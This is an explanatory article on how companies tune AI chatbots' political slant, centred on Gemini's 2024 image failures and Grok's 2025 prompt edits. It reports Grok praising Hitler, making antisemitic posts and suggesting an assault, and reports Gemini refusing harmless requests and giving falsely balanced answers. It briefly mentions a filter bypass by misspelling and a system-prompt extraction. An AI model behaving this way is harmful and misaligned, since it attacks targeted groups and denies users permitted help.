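# "Woke" and "anti-woke" tuning of AI models: does each correction replace one distortion with another?

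## What do "woke" and "anti-woke" tuning mean, and what counts as a distortion?

"Woke" and "anti-woke" tuning are informal names for changes a company makes to an AI model to shift how it handles politics, race, sex and similar subjects. Most of the argument concerns chatbots that run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2024, Gemini drew historical figures with the wrong race or sex, and critics called it woke. In July 2025, xAI told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and Grok then made antisemitic posts.

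Critics on the right call a model woke when its answers favour progressive views or seem to put diversity ahead of accuracy. Some don't separate the two complaints. The Daily Beast, in *Why Woke Chatbots Are the New Culture War Battlefields*, quotes a December 2022 tweet in which Musk equated training an AI to be woke with training it to lie. In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order on which language models federal agencies may buy, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order uses the word "woke" only in its title and attacks "diversity, equity, and inclusion" in the text. Under that heading it includes two faults that a model could have separately: distorting facts about race or sex, which is a matter of accuracy, and using concepts like unconscious bias and systemic racism, which is a matter of viewpoint.

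xAI uses the label to sell its product. A spokesperson called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence", as Miller (2026) reported in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*. OpenAI prefers to talk about "political bias" and objectivity.

Both words are partisan labels, and people still dispute them. In a speech on December 1, 2026, Vice President JD Vance said that the makers of nearly every major model hold secular, progressive views and build them into its answers, according to webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026). Four days later, Molloy (2026), in *The Right's “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well*, called the accusation a con and named Musk as the one person caught building his views into a model's answers.

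### Where a company can move a model's slant

Slant is a less loaded word for a consistent tendency in a model's answers to favour one political side, whatever the question. A company can change this slant at several points, from the first training run to the moment a user types a question.

Developers' influence on a model's politics starts with the choice of training text. For *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from six datasets behind three families of open models and used other language models to label each one left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the documents in the main training sets took a side, but left-leaning documents were at least 1.66 times as common as right-leaning ones in every dataset. Across eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the researchers found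 an average correlation of 0.88 between the stance of the text and the stance of the model. They note that this does not prove that changing the text would change the model. Filtering also looks like a hard way to shift the political balance of the text in practice, since datasets that developers had filtered in quite different ways still leaned in nearly the same direction.

Next, companies pay people to score a model's answers, train a second model (a reward model) to predict those scores, and train the chatbot to give answers that score well. Whoever writes the raters' instructions can therefore influence the chatbot's slant. Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* describes the instructions xAI gave its raters. In one example, Grok had answered that yes, racism against white people is possible, then added a "however" about systemic racism. xAI marked the answer as a violation of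 its principles because the yes should have stayed "a hard yes".

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples. David Rozado (2024), in *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, needed only modest computing power and politically selected text to move models to chosen regions of the political spectrum. The results can be inconsistent, though. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave two political quizzes to Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing site Gab had tuned to be conservative. Arya scored in the most right-wing category of one quiz, but it changed its answers to 42.5% of the questions when the researchers asked again. Schaul (2026), in the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, later asked for short written answers and found that Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times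 as often as right-leaning ones. The model may have changed between the tests. It is also plausible that the tuning worked much better on quiz answers than on prose.

The quickest way for a company to tune a model is to edit its system prompt, the set of instructions placed before every conversation. This changes the model's behaviour without retraining it. The "politically incorrect" line that xAI gave Grok was one such instruction, as Czopek (2025) explains in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*.

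Many chatbots also search the web before they answer, so a company can change their political slant by choosing which sources they use. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes a test in which the research studio Convovo asked models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US races and made them name one candidate. Grok picked the Republican in 92% of its answers. Its search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of the answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, for 23%. This doesn't show that the sources produced the picks. Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's platform Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all conservative, but still scored left of centre on both Brookings quizzes.

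Finally, a company decides which requests the model should refuse. A rule that mostly blocks one side's requests changes the model's political slant, even if every answer it still gives is accurate. A rule that applies to everyone does not necessarily do so, as when Gemini refused to answer all the Brookings quiz questions. In his order, Trump criticizes a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists unjustified political refusals among five forms of bias.

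### The left slant the models started with

Most chatbots leaned left before any company tried to tune that lean out of them. *POW* (2025), a paper on the range of political opinions that models will express, sums up the early work. In 2023 Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and 14 gave left-leaning results. A year later Rozado tested 24 models and found 23 left of centre.

The usual explanation for models' left lean is the text they are first trained on. Brookings points to Reddit, whose users lean left, and to Wikipedia, and the counts by Ceron and colleagues are consistent with this. The other common explanation is the later training. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues in which models leaned conservative after their first training and moved left after tuning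 on human ratings. In the one model family that Ceron and colleagues could follow through every stage, however, the left-leaning pattern was already present after the first training. But the fine-tuning data were also the most lopsided, with about six left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, so both explanations may be partly right. Rozado saw a clear slant only after fine-tuning, and warns that untuned models answer political questions so incoherently that an earlier slant could go undetected.

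Training a model for truth may itself push it left. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models only on true and false statements, such as science facts and facts from Wikipedia, after removing the few political items. They then had these models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on matching topics. In 11 of 12 cases, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average. On taxes, the right-leaning ones did better. The researchers found that writing style mostly couldn't account for the pattern. The experiment doesn't show whether some left-leaning statements, on climate for instance, are closer to the established facts or whether the models picked up something irrelevant that happens to go with left-wing text.

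Rozado says explicitly that the test results are not evidence for Vance's allegation that the companies made their models lean left on purpose. Early versions of Grok leaned left too, although its owner, Elon Musk, wanted the opposite. In the comments on *Grok Grok*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader guessed that Musk had blamed rival companies' deliberate tuning and told xAI to leave that step out, but still ended up with a model that had the internet's slant.

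The tests themselves may also produce part of the measured lean. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) argues that models adapt their answers to the sort of person who seems to be asking.

### Slant and accuracy are separate measurements

None of this settles whether a left-leaning model is a less accurate one. Factual accuracy is agreement between an answer's checkable claims and the best available evidence, and a simple model shows how it relates to slant. Put every answer on a line, with answers that please the left below zero and answers that please the right above it. Then:

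answer = what the evidence supports + slant + random error

A political slant is the same on every question. Random error, such as a wrong figure the model has picked up somewhere, varies and has no political direction.

As an example, a model answers ten yes-or-no questions about an imaginary country, and the true answer to each is yes. Five of the true answers please the left and five please the right. The evidence for them ranges in strength from 1 (barely enough to settle the question) to 5 (overwhelming). The model starts with a slant of 2.5 points to the left. On questions 3 and 8, it also has a random error of 6 points, away from the truth.

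| Invented question | Truth pleases | Evidence | Slant 2.5 left | Slant 2.5 right | No slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Did jobs hold steady after the minimum wage rose? | left | 1 | correct | wrong | correct |
| 2. Did crime stay flat while immigration grew? | left | 2 | correct | wrong | correct |
| 3. Did free school meals raise attendance? | left | 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4. Did clean-air rules save more than they cost? | left | 4 | correct | correct | correct |
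| 5. Did free clinics cut emergency visits? | left | 5 | correct | correct | correct |
| 6. Did rent control shrink the supply of flats? | right | 1 | wrong | correct | correct |
| 7. Did extra police patrols reduce burglary? | right | 2 | wrong | correct | correct |
| 8. Did work rules for benefits raise employment? | right | 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 9. Did the business tax cut raise investment? | right | 4 | correct | correct | correct |
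| 10. Did independent schools raise test scores? | right | 5 | correct | correct | correct |
| Wrong answers | | | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Answers that please left / right | | | 7 / 3 | 3 / 7 | 5 / 5 |

On question 7 the evidence is worth 2 points to the right and the slant is 2.5 points to the left, so the answer falls just on the left side and is wrong. Suppose the company now pushes every answer 5 points to the right, which changes the slant to 2.5 points to the right. Questions 6 and 7 come out correct, but questions 1 and 2 are now wrong. On question 2, for example, the evidence is worth only 2 points to the left, so the new slant outweighs it. Seven of the ten answers pleased the left before the change and seven please the right after it, but the number of wrong answers is still four.

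The original mistakes on questions 6 and 7 are stance-driven distortions, meaning errors caused by pushing an answer towards a political side and not by the evidence. The attempt to correct them is an overcorrection, a change that goes past the accurate answer and creates the opposite distortion. Two honest testers could disagree about the result, because one who asked only questions 6 to 10 would see errors drop from three to one, while one who asked only questions 1 to 5 would see them rise from one to three.

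If the random errors average zero, the average squared distance between answer and evidence is s² + v, where s is the slant and v is the variance of the random errors. In the example, this is 6.25 + 7.2 = 13.45 for both the left-slanted and right-slanted models, because squaring removes the sign. Pushing the left-slanted model rightward reduces this error if the push is smaller than 5 points, twice the original slant, and reduces it most at 2.5 points.

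The last column shows that best case. Taking out the slant halves the number of wrong answers, and the two that remain have nothing to do with politics. To fix everything, the company would have to move answers 6, 7 and 8 to the right of where they started and answer 3 to the left, and leave the other six unchanged. A uniform push can't do this, so someone has to check each answer against the evidence.

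The even split in that column comes from how the example is set up. If the truth pleased the left on seven questions out of ten, a perfectly accurate model would give seven answers that please the left, and a model that split its answers evenly would get at least two wrong. So counting which side a model's answers please doesn't measure slant as the formula defines it. Real slants also vary by topic. The reward models that Fulay and colleagues tested leaned left on climate and right on taxes, and pushing such a model rightward on every topic would make its tax answers worse.

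An answer can also be distorted when every sentence in it is true. OpenAI makes this point about one-sided framing and selective evidence. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) sorts the problem into four types: treating one position as the only defensible one, using loaded wording or uneven hedging, leaving out one side's facts or arguments, and making moral judgements that go beyond the evidence. Such omissions also count as stance-driven distortions.

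### Questions of value

Whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment is a factual question, even if it may be hard to answer. Whether to raise it is a question of value, because the answer also depends on how much weight a person gives to the workers who gain and those who lose. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher whom Schaul interviewed, said most political questions are like this: "You have to take the facts, and then you have to add your values".

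Such questions may have no true answer to use as the first term of the formula. A tester can still observe whether a model's answers favor one side. In the Washington Post test, answers from the OpenAI and DeepSeek models opposed the death penalty, which most Americans support. Differing from public opinion isn't a factual error. A tester can also check for even-handedness, meaning that requests from opposite political sides get the same quality of help and the same scrutiny.

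Both camps tend to blur this line. Musk promoted Grok 4.20 with a comparison in which Grok answered "No" to whether America is on stolen land, while ChatGPT's and Claude's answers amounted to yes and Gemini called the matter complex. xAI's spokesperson described Grok's answers as "evidence-based". Historical evidence is relevant, since treaties and seizures are on record. But a one-word answer also depends on a view of what makes land stolen and whether the theft lapses with time, and on those points neither yes nor no can be called the accurate answer.

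## What went wrong with Gemini in February 2024?

In February 2024, Gemini produced pictures of Black women as US senators in the 1800s, when none had served. Google had tuned the chatbot to draw a range of people because earlier image generators had drawn mostly white ones, but the tuning also took effect where the historical record rules out such a range. The pictures were wrong on a question of fact, unlike answers about whether America is on stolen land, which is partly a question of value.

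### From launch to pause

On February 1, Google announced image generation for its chatbot, then called Bard, in *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). It renamed the chatbot Gemini a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google apologizes over Gemini image generation inaccuracies* (2024). A separate model, Imagen 2, generated the images.

Complaints increased rapidly in the week of February 19. Robertson reports in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* that a former Google employee posted results for "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman" that seemed to show mostly or only people of color. Right-wing accounts took up the complaint and asked Gemini for pictures of historical subjects. A request for a German soldier from 1943 produced what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. For a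 US senator from the 1800s, Gemini offered a set of "diverse" pictures that included apparently Black and Native American women, although the first female senator, a white woman, served in 1922.

These complaints mixed objections to historical images with objections to images of people today. As Robertson points out, an all-white set of German soldiers from 1943 would make historical sense, but American women are diverse, and no small set of invented portraits of them is the correct one.

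Gemini's behavior also varied from one attempt to the next. When Robertson asked for the Founding Fathers on February 21, nearly all the men in the pictures were white. On a desktop computer, Gemini refused to draw Nazi-era soldiers, but it drew them for a colleague on a phone. One user got past the filter by misspelling "soldier" as "Solidier", according to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini’s ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*. Most of the public evidence is screenshots that people shared because they were striking, so it can't show how often Gemini got history wrong.

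Gemini also refused some requests for pictures of white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reports that Fox News Digital asked for one several times and got similar refusals each time. Gemini's stated reason was that such a picture "reinforces harmful stereotypes and generalizations about people based on their race".

Google first admitted "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" but defended the wide range of people Gemini depicted as generally a good thing. On Thursday, February 22, it stopped Gemini from generating any images of people. Morris (2024), in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, named Musk among the critics who had called the company woke.

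### The two faults Google named

The next day, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) described what the company had wanted. Someone who asks for football players or a person walking a dog should probably see people of more than one ethnicity. Someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that, and pictures of particular historical settings should be accurate.

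Raghavan named two faults:

- Google's tuning for variety ignored "cases that should clearly not show a range".
- Over time the model became far more cautious than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

The first fault explains the senators and soldiers, and the second explains at least some of the refusals. The post doesn't describe the tuning or explain why the caution grew. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* attributed the failures to Gemini rewriting users' prompts to make the images more diverse.

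This technique, called a diversity intervention, adds an instruction that makes an image generator show people of varied race or sex. Albergotti (2024), in *Google’s AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma*, explains the two usual ways to add one. A company can put a standing rule in the system prompt, or use software to change each user's request before the image model receives it. The user may never see either addition. The analyst Dylan Patel got ChatGPT to reveal its system prompt, which included a rule for images to "use all different descents with equal probability".

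Applied literally, a rule like that would make an accurate picture of German soldiers very unlikely. If each of four soldiers were equally likely to be any of five descents, all four would be white in about one picture in 625 (1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5). Google's wording isn't public, and Gemini's output was less regular than this, but any rule that ignores the subject of the picture has the same weakness.

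Companies added these rules because image generators tend to draw whatever is typical in the captioned pictures they learn from. DALL-E 2, an earlier OpenAI image model, drew white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director", according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities. Robertson cites a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which "a productive person" produced only white people, almost all of them men, while "a person at social services" produced what looked like people of color. These pictures were distorted too, since many productive people are neither white nor male.

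OpenAI's attempted fix sometimes corrected too little and sometimes too much. When Albergotti asked DALL-E for a group of orthopedic surgeons, it drew five white men despite its diversity rules. It refused to draw a beautiful white model, and when asked for a beautiful Black model, it drew women who weren't Black. These were single attempts, but the results resemble Google's two faults closely enough to suggest that the method was to blame, not only one company's politics.

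Critics disagreed about the motive. Many conservatives accused Google of an anti-white bias. Albergotti (2024) argued in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* that Google had made technical errors in the controls on top of the model and that nobody at the company had set out to draw the pope as a woman. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, saw "abject timidity" at best, meaning that Google had distorted information to avoid criticism.

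The last two explanations are compatible. A company that fears headlines about all-white CEOs will check what its model produces when asked for CEOs, but may never think to ask it for German soldiers. The pictures of Black Nazis are also evidence against a deliberate plan, because it's hard to think of a political cause they would serve.

### The text answers

After the pause, attention moved to Gemini's written answers. The statistician Nate Silver asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it replied that it was impossible to say (NDTV, *Gemini AI's Stance On Elon Musk And Hitler Shocks Internet*, 2024). A longer version of the reply, in Business Today (2024), included the fact that Hitler's actions had led directly to millions of deaths, but concluded that "there is no right or wrong answer".

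So Gemini had the decisive fact but didn't use it. The result was false balance, or presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence favors one. The comparison also involves values, but hardly anyone holds values that would make the two sides close.

Gemini failed in the opposite way when asked whether it would be acceptable to misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a well-known trans woman, if nothing else could prevent a nuclear apocalypse. It said that this would never be acceptable. Kleinman, in *Why Google's 'woke' AI problem won't be an easy fix*, adds that Jenner disagreed. Gemini took a side this time, but it applied a rule against misgendering without weighing the harm of a nuclear apocalypse.

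Gemini also refused ordinary writing requests. Users reported that it cited ethical concerns when they asked for a job advert for an oil and gas company or for help selling a goldfish. Stratechery lists meat and fossil fuels among the things Gemini wouldn't promote. Refusals about oil and meat probably affect people on the right more, which makes them a source of slant. The goldfish refusal looks like simple overcaution, the second of the two faults Raghavan identified.

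A Google spokesperson called the Hitler answer "appalling and inappropriate" and promised an update so that Gemini would no longer show it. That update might not fix whatever had produced the answer. On February 27 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, wrote in a memo to staff, which Albergotti published in full, that some of the text and image responses had offended users and "shown bias", and called this "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch procedures and more testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. He did not explain the text answers. In a letter, the Office of Senator Lummis complained that Google had made no public statement about them, and asked the company to commit to putting factual accuracy before ideology.

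Since then, Gemini has tended to avoid political questions. Raghavan had already advised people to rely on Google Search for current events and "hot-button topics". Gemini refused the Brookings quizzes and gave a noncommittal answer about stolen land, which fits that pattern, but two observations don't establish a company policy. Such a policy would avoid favoring a party, but it could also lead Gemini to decline to judge when it should, as it did with Silver's question.

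### What a diversity instruction costs in accuracy

Later in 2024, Wan, Wu and colleagues measured how much a diversity instruction damages historical accuracy in general, which couldn't be measured from the screenshots. Their paper, *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, applied a test called DoFaiR to DALL-E 3 and an older open model, Stable Diffusion 2.0. They couldn't include Gemini because Google was still blocking it from generating pictures of people.

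DoFaiR has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about sex. Each pairs a historical event with a group of people who took part, and records which races or sexes were present and which was the most common. A language model proposed the events and then labeled them using Wikipedia passages. Two people checked a sample of 130 cases and found about 93% of the labels correct.

The researchers asked each image model for the faces of representative people from the group, then repeated the request with two versions of a diversity instruction. One specified people "from diverse racial groups", and the other added a clause on whether anyone could have had the role regardless of skin color. FairFace software sorted the faces in each picture into seven racial groups.

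A picture scores a point for each of the seven groups that is either present in both the picture and the historical record or absent from both. Suppose the record for the Founding Fathers contains only white people and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian faces. The picture gets points for white people and for the four groups absent from both, so it scores five out of seven, or 71%. Flipping a coin for each group would score 50% on average.

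On average, the two instructions lowered factual accuracy by about 11%. This is a relative fall and not a drop of 11 percentage points. The clearest results are DALL-E 3's scores for which racial groups were present:

| What DALL-E 3 received | First instruction | Second instruction |
|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| Diversity instruction alone | 56.6% | 56.4% |
| Instruction and "Think step by step" | 64.8% | 62.9% |
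| Instruction and facts a language model recalled | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| Instruction and facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 69.5% |

In the first column, accuracy fell by 8.3 points when the researchers added the diversity instruction, from about 4.5 correct groups out of seven to 4.0. When they kept that instruction and added the historical facts, it rose to 4.8.

With no added instruction (the top row), DALL-E 3 was wrong about more than a third of the groups, and its pictures showed on average 1.3 more racial groups than the record did. OpenAI's own diversity rules may explain part of this, but they can't explain why Stable Diffusion, which the researchers ran themselves, scored only 63.7% without an instruction. Some of the errors may also come from FairFace, since a picture loses points if the software mistakes a white face for a Latino one. Even so, a company that only deleted its diversity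 instruction would still not get historically accurate pictures.

Adding facts worked better than removing the instruction, by 3.7 points in one column and 4.6 in the other. But the source of the facts mattered, since those a language model recalled from its training helped with one instruction but left the other below the starting score. Asking the language model to reason step by step was not enough either. It sometimes correctly worked out that only men had taken part in an event, then planned how to add women because the instruction called for diversity.

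One reason to discount the Wikipedia result somewhat is that Wan and colleagues looked up the helpful facts with the same kind of search they had used to make the answer key. The experiment therefore shows that DALL-E 3 draws groups more accurately when someone gives it the relevant facts, but a company would have to find those facts for every request, including requests about events that Wikipedia covers badly.

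Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Fact-or-Fair*, proved that some cost is unavoidable if a model has to be both accurate and diverse on the same questions. Take questions with k possible answers, one of them correct. If the model is right a share a of the time, the evenness of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, can be at most

−[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

With four racial groups, a model that is always right has an evenness of 0, because it gives the same group each time it is asked the same question. A perfectly even model is right only 25% of the time, and one that is right 70% of the time can have an evenness of at most 0.68.

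The limit applies only within one kind of question. Huang and colleagues want models to be accurate on questions about statistics, such as which group has the highest poverty rate, and even-handed in guesses about individuals, such as which of four shoppers is a thief. A model that can tell the two kinds apart can do well on both. Gemini had the same problem with its pictures. It needed to recognize that "a German soldier from 1943" allows very little of the variety that "football players" allows.

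A similar confusion may affect text models. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) argues that models can make serious factual errors when they have to treat all groups identically, even where a difference matters. It proposes that this happens because the models replace a hard question about fairness with an easier one.

One way to avoid the confusion is to vary only what the user has left open. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) describes a method, FairPro, that keeps "a male art teacher" male but varies traits such as ethnicity and clothing. This would have produced Raghavan's white veterinarian, but it isn't enough for history, where prompts often don't state the fact that matters. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025) contrasts "firewoman", which states the person's sex, with "pope", where the model has to infer it from background knowledge. In its tests, diversity methods often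 put implausible people into historical scenes, and a method did better when a language model chose traits to suit the context. *FairImagen* (2025) also found that a prompt-based method added women to historically male roles, while the paper's own method kept the roles male.

### Google's image models since the pause

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab DeepMind, said in February 2024 that fixing the image generator would take weeks. Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told Kleinman this was presumptuous because "there's no single answer to what the outputs should be". The fix took months at least. Wan and colleagues built DoFaiR with a language model released in May 2024, and Gemini's feature for generating images of people was still unavailable when they ran their tests.

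By January 2026 a Google model was drawing people again, and nearly all the people it drew from neutral prompts were white. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana, for 1,600 pictures using prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". Face-analysis software classified 95.9% of the people as white, none as Black or Asian, and 93.7% as women. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew mostly men, but 96.9% of the people it drew were white.

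*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared another Google model, Imagen 4 Fast, with US census figures. The model over-represented white people by 20% when the prompt named an occupation. It fell short of the true Black share in every prompt where that share was above 5%, including "a person from Baltimore".

Both audits tested the image models directly, while the 2024 failures came from the Gemini app, where Google can add its own instructions. The audits therefore don't show that Google went from too much diversity to too little. The underlying models may have defaulted to white people all along. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) found a similar default in Stable Diffusion, where the white share of people in pictures of occupations rose slightly across four versions, from 56.7% in the oldest to 62.0% in the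 newest.

Neither audit of Google's models used historical prompts. *Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025), the broadest test on history, generated 30,000 images with three open models. Each prompt placed an everyday activity in one of ten periods, such as a person listening to music in the 18th century. The models generally drew too many white people, and one model, FLUX.1, also drew too many men, even in cooking scenes. In a few categories, including religion and farming, the models sometimes drew too many non-white people. The study compared the images with a language model's estimates of who would have been there, so only large gaps mean much.

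The models also put headphones in the 18th century and a laptop in the 1930s. About a fifth of Stable Diffusion 3's 19th-century images contained something from the wrong period. Mistakes like these favor neither political side, and changing a diversity instruction would not fix them.

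## What did xAI change in Grok, and what followed?

Between February and July 2025, xAI repeatedly edited the system prompt of its chatbot Grok, including instructions on how to treat Musk, the news media and "politically incorrect" claims. Grok's answers to many political questions moved right, and on July 8 it posted praise of Hitler for hours. xAI has published Grok's prompts since May 2025, so outsiders can compare many of the instructions with the answers that followed, which they can't do with Google's unpublished diversity instructions.

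### The first complaints and edits

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* explains that Musk has advertised Grok as the most "based" chatbot, meaning the one least influenced by liberal dogma. But after its launch in November 2023, some users complained that Grok was woke too. When the internet personality Jordan Peterson raised this, Musk blamed the training text and called the internet "overrun with woke nonsense", according to TechCentral. Counts of political documents in other models' training sets support the idea that training text leans left, but they don't show that it is nonsense.

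In February 2025, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network. The reasoning it displayed included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the instruction was real (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI removed it as soon as users noticed. The instruction excluded sources because of their conclusions, so Grok's answer would be wrong whenever those sources were right.

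Removing it didn't bring back all of Grok's old answers. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. Grok had also become more cautious about climate change and Trump's approach to democracy. The Decoder suspected that xAI was using other methods, such as fine-tuning, but an ordinary model update or different search results could also explain the change.

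Early on May 14, someone at xAI changed the prompt again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim about organized killings of white farmers, in replies about baseball, taxes and a picture of a dog. Czopek quotes Grok's reply to a question about a baseball pitcher's pay, which never mentions baseball and calls the genocide claim "highly debated". The reply also mentioned that South African courts had rejected the claim, but "highly debated" still made it sound more credible than the evidence supports.

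The next day Grok said it was "skeptical" that about six million Jews had died in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggested that the altered prompt had told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general and that Grok had applied this to the Holocaust too. That wording comes from Grok's own description of its prompt, which may be unreliable. Kröger and Barkett (2025) point out in *Don't Change My View* that xAI never made the altered prompt public.

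xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that violated its core values. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to review every edit before it took effect, and to have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

### The instructions of July 6

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. He also asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Czopek found that the replies included claims that secondhand smoke isn't real and that COVID-19 vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. It's unclear whether xAI trained Grok on any of this material.

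On Friday, July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That Sunday, xAI added two lines to the prompt, which NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes:

- Grok should "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".
- Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were "well substantiated".

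*Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that the May version of the prompt had already warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the AI education nonprofit CivAI, considered the new version more aggressive. It told Grok to presume that media sources were biased, at least in their opinions, instead of leaving it to work out whether they were right.

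Many accounts of the line about politically incorrect claims leave out its condition. Taken literally, the line allowed only claims with good evidence behind them, which factual accuracy also requires. But "politically incorrect" usually describes claims that offend progressives, and the two new lines didn't similarly encourage Grok to make well-substantiated claims that offend conservatives. A model that followed the instruction perfectly could therefore still become more willing to state facts that are awkward for progressives than facts that are awkward for conservatives.

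Users soon reported right-leaning answers. In one, Grok wrote that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental", cited the conservative Heritage Foundation, and pointed to "needed reforms like Project 2025", a right-wing policy plan. Whether electing more Democrats would be good for the country is largely a question of values, so the answer is clearer evidence of slant than of factual error.

### The posts of July 8

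Two days later, Grok made much plainer errors. A troll account under the name Cindy Steinberg had called children who died in a flood at a Texas summer camp "future fascists". Grok claimed to recognize the account's owner in a screenshot of a video and wrote of the surname, "Every damn time", a phrase from an antisemitic meme. NPR found what seemed to be the same video in a 2021 TikTok post, and the woman in it appeared to have no connection to the account.

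Asked which 20th-century figure could best deal with "this problem", Grok named Hitler. It told another user that Hitler's methods, including camps, would be effective. Jewish Insider reported that Grok also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video game character, and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and assaulting him. When people objected, Grok replied with phrases such as "truth ain't always comfy". None of these claims about Jews was well substantiated, so Grok had broken the requirement in its published prompt that such claims be well substantiated.

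xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line that day. Shortly after 5 p.m. Central Time it also shut Grok off temporarily, according to News From The States. The Anti-Defamation League, which had defended Musk earlier in the year, called the updated Grok "irresponsible, dangerous and antisemitic".

### Two explanations

Reporters first pointed to the system prompt lines xAI had published on July 6. Aaron Snoswell, who researches AI accountability, also thought they were likely key factors (*How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*). Patrick Hall, who teaches machine learning at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. On this view, those lines made offensive text more likely, and including the words "well substantiated" did little to prevent it.

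xAI gave another explanation on the night of July 11. It said that a code change at about 11 p.m. Pacific Time on July 7 had reactivated a set of old instructions for the Grok bot on X, and that they had stayed active for 16 hours. The company then ran ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system at a time to see which part matters. It blamed three lines, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes:

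- The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
- The second told it to reflect the "tone, context and language" of the post it was answering.
- The third told it to reply "just like a human" and "keep it engaging".

xAI said these lines made Grok prioritize engaging replies over its core values and echo the views already in a thread, including hate speech. Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, told lawmakers that the underlying language model was not at fault, according to Jewish Insider. Musk had already said on July 9 that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts".

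The timing favors xAI's account. The published lines had been in place since Sunday, but the Hitler posts came on Tuesday. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. Pacific Time is 3 p.m. the next day (5 p.m. Central), about when xAI shut Grok off. The instruction to match a post's tone also explains how neo-Nazi accounts could goad Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. xAI later restored permission for politically incorrect answers, apparently without another episode on this scale, so that permission alone probably wasn't enough to cause the posts.

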